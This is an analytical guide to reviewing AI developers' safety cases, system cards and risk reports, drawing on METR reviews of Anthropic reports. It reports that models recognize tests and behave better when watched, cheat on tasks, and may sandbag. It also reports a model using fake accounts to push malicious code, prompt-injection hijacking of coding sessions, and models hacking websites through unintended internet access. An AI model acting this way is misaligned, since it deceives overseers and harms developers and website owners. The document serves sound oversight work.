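The safety case may have been research rather than the basis for deciding to deploy the model. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell from these documents which purpose the case served, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. The ten acknowledged doubts are a reasonable list of further work if the case was research, but if DeepMind relied on it to deploy the model, it needed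 a reason for accepting each doubt.

Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent test of whether Assurance 2.0 is the right standard. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This technique is meant to counter the original authors' confirmation bias, but it makes the reviewers more likely to find faults than to notice adequate answers. Neither limitation affects the finding about the missing reasons, which anyone can check against DeepMind's paper.

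### Reading a table of open defeaters

A developer can make its unanswered doubts easier to judge by listing them with a status and a severity. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) does this for an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The paper also sketches how its method would apply to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

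The team first tried to build RobotCorp's safety case on DeepMind's. This worked badly, partly because DeepMind's argument assumes DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, far less than the $1 billion that the reviewers had treated as severe harm. The team therefore withdrew the assumption about oversight and added its own controls, but kept DeepMind's argument as secondary support.

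The resulting table has 18 defeaters. These six show the range of statuses:

| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The inherited assumption about oversight lacked evidence | Superseded by new controls | Low |
| One of the new controls has no precedent, so nobody knows what targets to set for it | Acknowledged, unresolved | Moderate |
| The human comparison data are noisy, and two of the five comparisons come out the other way | Open, acknowledged | Moderate |
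| "Basic situational awareness" has no precise definition | Open | Moderate |
| The model could recognize tests and adjust its behavior | Open | High for DeepMind's argument, inapplicable to the controls |
| Using the agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways | Open | High |

Only the first of the 18 has been replaced. The other 17 are still unresolved in some form, and Barrett and colleagues rate six of them high in severity for at least part of the case. They say an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, and warn against treating it as evidence that the case will fail. Similarly, under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater makes a claim unsupported, not false, so the case doesn't yet support using the agent.

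The team accepted this and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence. This is a level 4 answer for the present decision, which can be made while the defeaters are still open. The defeaters will matter again when the company considers deployment.

The severity column is more useful than the status column. The authors don't explain how "Open, acknowledged" differs from "Acknowledged, unresolved", and a reviewer should treat both as unanswered. One defeater has the status "Addressed, unresolved", although in Assurance 2.0 "addressed" means the developer has fixed the problem. The severity entries often include what could resolve the doubt. For example, a better definition would settle what "basic situational awareness" means, but the authors say no further evidence or argument can remove the doubt about employees' behavior.

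The authors give the superseded assumption a low rating because the new controls are stricter than the assumption they replaced. That rating may be premature, because RobotCorp had not yet gathered evidence that the controls work. Until it does, it has a plan for a level 4 answer and only an argument that the plan will succeed. Similarly, evaluation awareness is irrelevant to the controls only if the evidence for them doesn't come from tests the model could recognize.

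Barrett and colleagues also suggest questions for detecting a case that is coherent only because it leaves out awkward facts. One is whether the authors acknowledge doubts "only locally" but neutralize them "globally", as happens when a caveat in the body has no effect on the summary. Another is whether the case is coherent only because the authors have narrowed the system's boundary. Reviewers should ask the second question of any developer that answers a doubt by narrowing its claim, because the narrower claim may no longer cover what customers do with the model.

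## Reviewing a model card or system card

DeepMind set out its argument step by step, so the reviewers could match each doubt to a premise. System cards are harder to review because they contain hundreds of test results and much less argument. For each important result, a reviewer has to ask what the developer disclosed about the test and, separately, how the developer justified its conclusion.

### From short records to long reports

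In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, records of one or two pages covering a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people and any caveats. Many developers skipped the caveats. Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reported in 2024 that developers had filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

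The largest companies' cards now include many caveats. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers seven areas, from catastrophic risks to the model's own welfare. In it, Anthropic admits that its main automated behavior audit has thin coverage of very long tasks, and that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught several recent incidents. The reviewer has to work out which of these admissions affected a conclusion.

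### Strong scores, little explanation

In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Its main criticism was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported that their models did well on tests for dangerous capabilities, then declared the models safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

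OpenAI wrote in its card for o3 that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests, describing the first as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its high-risk threshold, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

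DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help users through the main bottlenecks in making such weapons, but the only results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic also thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so Sonnet 4 being weaker was poor evidence that it lacked them.

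AI Lab Watch also accused the companies of weak elicitation, which is the doubt about A1. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its argument did not support it.

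AI Lab Watch admits to cherry-picking the elicitation examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The charge about missing explanations is easier to check, since a reader can look for them in the card. But it applies unevenly, since DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety even though DeepMind never stated its threshold.

### Disclosed but not justified

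*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist, developed with 23 experts, for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A developer that cannot safely publish a detail can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's confirmation. As with Staufer and colleagues' scores, full marks would show only that the reporting is complete.

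In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalizing them. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives (for human or automated graders, for example), so Reed and colleagues count 23. Eight of these were fully met by at least one company, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none.

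No single test came close to that combined record. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. For the best-reported tests of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the counts were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

The three cards also show how a developer can disclose a fact without giving readers what they need to judge the conclusion:

| Model | What the developer disclosed | What readers still needed |
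|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its scores next to those of earlier Gemini models | Human experts' scores on the same tests |
| o3 | That it took a virology test with one right answer per question | That this version is easier, and perhaps too easy for strong models |
| Claude Opus 4 | Thresholds for individual tests | How the results would combine into a higher risk rating |

Reed and colleagues filled the first gap with published expert scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. DeepMind's conclusion may still have been right, but readers could not tell how much defending it needed.

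The most important omission was that none of the companies stated concretely which results would have led it to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of using fixed cut-offs. They suggest that it publish in advance a non-binding example of results that would signal higher risk. They reviewed three cards from one season, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

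### What the companies changed

Later documents address part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* asks evaluators to share evidence that their results are valid and to explain how they checked for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task.

Anthropic's September 2026 card contains much of the explanation that AI Lab Watch had found missing. Anthropic gives a rationale for its automated tests on novel biological weapons and a benchmark for a notable score, and calls the skills the tests measure "necessary but insufficient". Claude Mythos 5.1 scored well, beating the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants at designing RNA sequences. In a planning exercise, graders could not reliably tell teams of general biologists using the model from teams that included specialists, and Anthropic agreed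 that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

The relevant threshold is whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, so these results needed explaining. Anthropic explains them by noting that people who probed the model for help with weapons found it weak at new ideas, strategic judgment, representing the literature and technical calibration. But these people generally used an earlier version without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that version had more pronounced weaknesses than the released model. Anthropic answers that similar weaknesses are easy to observe in the released model, and says the difference modestly lowers its confidence. Apart from that small reduction in confidence, this is a level 1 answer, because Anthropic reports no side-by-side comparison of the two versions.

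A falsification condition is still missing. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next version had not crossed this threshold either, but asked what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it.

### Tests at their ceiling

If every model with a dangerous capability would pass a test, then a model that fails the test lacks that capability. A model that passes may still lack it, but once every new model passes, the test can no longer support a claim of safety.

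A ceiling can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the easier version of the virology test. When SecureBio, which developed the test, ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI's choice of the easier version was understandable, but the equal scores were still misleading.

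The table follows this caveat through successive editions, including one risk report:

| Edition | What the developer did | Level of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, early 2025 | Declared a biology benchmark saturated and stopped treating it as able to rule out danger | 4, for that benchmark |
| o3, April 2025 | Noted that a biology test was reaching saturation | 0 |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Reported results below the threshold and left out the earlier warning about the benchmark | None, because the caveat had disappeared |
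| Risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Conceded that its tests no longer ruled out entry-level research ability, and surveyed 16 staff | 3, on weak evidence |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (AI research) | Dropped the saturated tests, relied on other evidence and noted lower confidence | 4 for the old tests; the new evidence needs its own review |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (known weapons) | Applied protections as if the model had the capability | 4, for the release decision |

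The Claude 4 card is the most worrying because Anthropic stopped flagging an assumption it still relied on. The card would have looked the cleanest to someone reading it alone, since the omission is visible only in comparison with the previous edition.

Dropping a saturated test removes bad evidence without supplying better evidence. To assess AI research capability, Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. It also tracks a general capability trend and internal measures of research speed, and finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. METR's outside testing in September was consistent with this finding. Outsiders could inspect the scores from the old tests, but Anthropic withheld many of the internal measures from the public version of its August risk report.

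According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. That range includes the doubling that Anthropic had said it did not observe. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research.

### Evaluation awareness from card to card

Scores from a test that the model recognized may look normal, so a reviewer may not spot the problem as easily as saturation, which often shows in the scores. This matters beyond the cards. METR has raised the same doubt about a risk report, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to thresholds informed by tests. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, expects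 more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognized a test. OpenAI accepts that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One of the strongest answers came early, in the Sonnet 4.5 card of September 2025. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. This was a level 3 answer because the experiment could show that good behavior depended on recognizing the test, and to some extent it did.

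Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment. This response was at level 4 because Apollo avoided a conclusion that depended on A2. Anthropic released the model anyway, so its decision had to rest on other evidence.

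In April, Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so. A separate set of notes, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavior tests, the model's internal activity showed it considering that it might be in a test. That figure measures how often the model considers this possibility (level 3), but doesn't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't.

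In one simulated conversation in the September card, spanning many months, Mythos 5.1 behaved well towards a user who had become dependent on it, while a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the model took an unauthorized action even though the tool's output suggested that it thought the setting was fake, so awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, which is a level 1 answer.

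At level 3, Anthropic tested for deliberate underperformance. A grader model reviewed 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and found almost no sign of it. But this check covered only what the model wrote, so a model that deliberately underperformed without revealing it in its text could have passed.

In November, Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic defines a score that high to mean that internal readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company with acknowledging that awareness affects its confidence, but objects that it offers "little to no estimation" of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If that is right, Anthropic measured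 how often A2 is in doubt but left the size of the effect at level 0, a weaker answer than it gave for Sonnet 4.5.

One experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models often cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days and the main result comes from one artificial task, so peralice calls it tentative.

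Developers could give a useful level 2 answer by using their awareness figures to bound the effect. Suppose an audit finds misbehavior in 2% of transcripts, and the model recognizes the test in 43% of them and never misbehaves in those. All the misbehavior then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 2 / 57, or about 3.5%. If those transcripts resemble real use and the developer has detected every case of awareness, the true rate is less than twice the published one.

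The bound becomes useless as awareness approaches 100%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. With only 4% of transcripts left, the same 2% could mean a 50% misbehavior rate in real use. This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test won't necessarily act on it, but a developer would need other evidence to rule out a rate that high.

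Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. This also makes evaluation awareness harder to study. According to Apollo Research, a primary way for outside evaluators to detect it is to read the model's written reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

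More realistic tests are an obvious remedy, and they worked on older models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work inside an AI company. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, did little better than chance at telling the simulation from real use. That study and the December tests measured different things, so comparing their figures can't show how fast models' awareness of being tested has grown. But the figures do mean that a developer can't assume a test that seemed realistic to an older model will seem realistic to a new one.

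During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone settles this, a reviewer should not treat the better results as evidence of better alignment.

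OpenAI has looked for evidence outside conventional tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that models may recognize hand-written prompts as tests, and studies real conversations alongside such prompts. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, and simulating deployment. These are level 3 answers because they can reveal behavior that a recognizable test would miss.

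Real use has already revealed failures that pre-deployment tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure. OpenAI then paused access and built new tests from those failures.

OpenAI's announcements have been less careful. According to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the most aligned model in the world. In the system card, it claimed only that Astra had scored better on an evaluation than Sol, another OpenAI model. A reviewer who accepts the narrower claim still has to ask whether awareness affected both scores equally. The announcement didn't even mention a test, so its answer to the caveat was at level 0.

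### When a doubt changes the decision

Developers sometimes take precautions because of a doubt they cannot resolve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both precautions, like the one in Anthropic's September card, are level 4 answers for the release decision.

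It is then hard to decide which models the precaution should cover. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 but released Sonnet 4 without them. Poor reasoning about Sonnet 4 could therefore do more harm than the same reasoning about Opus 4, which had the protections whether or not the reasoning was sound.

In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks for which Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable, and the company again applied its protections for known weapons. It decided that the model fell short of the next threshold, which covers novel weapons, but still restricted the model's use in sensitive biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models. The tighter restrictions limit the damage if Anthropic is wrong about that threshold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar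 approach to the latest release. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Taking precautions can reduce the pressure to keep measuring. Anthropic writes that once the matching protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reviewer should then expect more evidence about the protections.

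Protections can also introduce weaknesses. When a cybersecurity filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tested whether an automated attacker could hijack coding sessions with hidden instructions, under conditions much more favorable to the attacker than real ones. The attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts, always through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An additional safeguard cut the overall success rate to 13%. A reviewer should therefore credit a precaution only after checking tests of the whole system users receive, including any older model that answers in the new one's place.

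## Reviewing a company's risk report

A risk report is easier to review than a system card because the developer has to argue for a rating, and an outsider can assess that argument claim by claim. Anthropic has published such reports since October 2025, and METR has reviewed several of them. These reports and reviews are the most complete public record of this kind of review.

### How METR grades a report

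*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic wrote the report, its first, as practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the organization asked Anthropic to complete its checklist of load-bearing assumptions.

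By March 2026 METR was rating each major claim itself. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers judged the claims on three dimensions:

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up?
- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and does Anthropic's confidence match the strength of the evidence?
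- Agreement: does the evidence strongly support the claim, whether it comes from the report or from elsewhere?

Because the last question lets in outside evidence, METR can agree with a claim that Anthropic argued badly.

METR also graded each problem it found. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't change the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably change that conclusion. In the fictional risk report, the doubt about A2 would be critical, since allowing for it raises the estimated yearly risk to about six times the published figure. The doubt about A3 would be significant at most.

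METR found eight significant issues in March and no critical ones, but it graded each issue separately. Several significant issues could together undermine a conclusion even if no single one would. Assurance 2.0 addresses this by limiting the combined severity of minor doubts. A reviewer who uses METR's scale should add a similar check by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if, say, half of the significant issues turned out to be justified.

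### The March review

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* examined eight ways in which Opus 4.6 might prepare the ground for a catastrophe, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic also made four general claims that counted against all eight. METR found the information adequate for all four, but its other ratings varied:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | METR's agreement |
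|---|---|---|
| 1: Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| 2: The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| 3: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4: Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

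Claim 2 only reports what Anthropic found, and that finding is worth little if the model could have hidden its goals. So although METR agreed with claim 2 as written, its uncertainty about claim 3 limits what a reader can conclude from claim 2.

The main reason for that uncertainty was evaluation awareness. Anthropic had devoted a section to the problem, but METR found no in-depth analysis of how awareness affected the model's behavior. METR expected the model to recognize the simulated scenarios as artificial, which would make good behavior in them uninformative. It also knew of misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. On METR's own tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although the software and detection methods differed between the two models. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight pathways, because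 the case against those three relied on the alignment assessment.

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic listed as load-bearing the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The new report also omitted this assumption. The omission was significant because one of the eight pathways was sabotage inside other AI developers, and the argument against that pathway would be much weaker if the assumption were false.

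METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The review also changed the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones, but the issue of evaluation awareness remained.

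Some private answers raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about the model's abilities, but made it slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Sixteen members of staff

METR's other major objection in March was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was the survey of 16 staff, none of whom expected the model to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

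At first, three people had said that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic did not also follow up with the people who had answered "no", it could have corrected mistakes in only one direction.

Even without these problems, 16 people are too few. Suppose they were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff. A result of zero out of 16 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 17% of all staff holding the opposite view:

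1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions about the model rather than its abilities. In its May review, METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

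Later polls show how far wrong a reviewer could go by treating employees' sense of their own productivity as a measure of research progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal votes in October in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which treated the votes as very loose evidence, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

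In March, METR thought it was still feasible to build tests that would establish an upper bound on current models' abilities. By September, Anthropic was again relying mainly on its staff's experience.

### A true conclusion with inadequate support

In May, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, but accepted the rating because of evidence from elsewhere. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes Anthropic's planned revisions into account and still finds the support inadequate.

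For someone deciding today whether Opus 4.6 is dangerous, METR's agreement with the report's conclusion matters more than its criticism of the argument. But some of METR's evidence, including the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field, became available only after Anthropic had released the model. That evidence can show that the rating was right, but it could not have informed the release decision. Anthropic might also use the same argument for a more capable model, and the outside evidence might then point the other way.

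A first year without a serious incident would also be weak evidence for the fictional developer's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk. If the true risk were 1 in 20, there would still be a 95% chance of no serious incident that year. An incident-free year would therefore favor the developer's estimate over the higher figure by a factor of only about 1.05 (0.999 / 0.95).

The February report also contained a rating that Anthropic later judged too low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had left out the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap in the filters lasted eleven months. The February argument therefore relied on a hidden assumption that the safeguards covered every place where people could use the models.

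Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still changed February's rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made other unknown problems of the same kind seem more likely. This is sensible, because finding one hidden assumption is evidence that there are more, so the correction should be larger than that gap alone would justify.

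### Four limitations and one rating

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low". By Mowshowitz's account, its argument divides most of this risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones (context-dependent). The risk from each part is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about these quantities and then states four limitations, each of which bears most directly on one claim:

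| Stated limitation | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|
| Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes | 1: Strong covert capabilities are unlikely |
| Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale | 3.1: Experience with earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely |
| Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes | 3.4: The alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely |
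| Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | 4: Expected harm from it is low |

The limitation about covert capabilities matters most, because Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail along with claim 1. In claim 3, for example, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four supporting claims that individually go no further than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If four independent checks each had a one in five chance of missing a misaligned model, all four would miss it only once in 625 cases. But a model with strong covert capabilities might evade several checks at once. If there were a 5% chance that it could evade all four, the chance that they all missed it would be at least 5%, however many similar checks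 Anthropic added.

Sudden changes with scale affect the rating less, because the report covers only models that existed on 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but without a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. This gives some reason to think that experience with Mythos 5 carries over to Model 2. It doesn't address the earlier, larger jump, so a reviewer would also need to read Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview. The cut-off date is a level 4 answer for the rating because it excludes later models, but it doesn't support applying the rating to the next release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 nine days after that date.

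Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably, and more so if the model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model has the most reason to change its behavior when it suspects a test, so measurements of how awareness affects well-behaved models could understate the problem. Claude reviewed the risk assessment for Anthropic's report and, by Mowshowitz's account, raised a related concern that training may have taught the models to do well on the measures Anthropic uses to judge them.

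Because of the doubt about context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic says it has less confidence in claim 4 than in claim 3. Stating the lower confidence next to the claim partly addresses the doubt. The argument then relies on claim 5, that Anthropic would probably limit the harm. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the open internet. In three incidents, models hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

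It is hard to establish whether Anthropic raised the rating because of these limitations, though it looks that way. Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" but did not say how much came from each of the four limitations, and in its September system card it linked the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz also points out that claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The overall risk cannot be lower than any of its components, so the overall rating would have been at least "low" even without the limitations section.

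Raising the rating by one level may also be too small a correction. Suppose, using invented figures, that "very low" means a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, "low" means 1 in 1,000, and a model with strong covert capabilities would carry a risk of 1 in 20. "Low" would then be high enough only if Anthropic were at least 98% sure of claim 1. A developer that raises a rating because of uncertainty should say which doubts it has allowed for and what further evidence would raise the rating again.

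A reviewer should also look for claims that have no matching limitation. None of the four limitations is about claim 7, that the threat modeling is sufficient, although Mowshowitz rejects that claim. He argues that handling the eight listed dangers is little evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defenses with those eight in mind. He also objects that the threat model leaves out harm a model causes incidentally while pursuing another aim, which was most of what he saw in the OpenAI incidents.

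METR reviewed this part of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. With that access, a reviewer can judge whether the claims support the rating, but cannot check the test records behind a claim such as the one about covert capabilities.

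### A threshold plausibly crossed

METR had much more access for the August report's section on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

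METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. But a doubt too small to change the "low" rating could still mean that Anthropic should already have been taking the steps the threshold was meant to trigger.

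The dispute is about whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anyone who relied on the public statement would have been more confident than Anthropic that the factor was below two.

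METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up. Taking March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the earlier rate, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A combined index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

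METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and if it had tripled, to about 2.6 times. So whether AI alone had doubled the pace depends on the actual speedup within METR's range. These estimates describe October, and the models could have been on the other side of the threshold in July.

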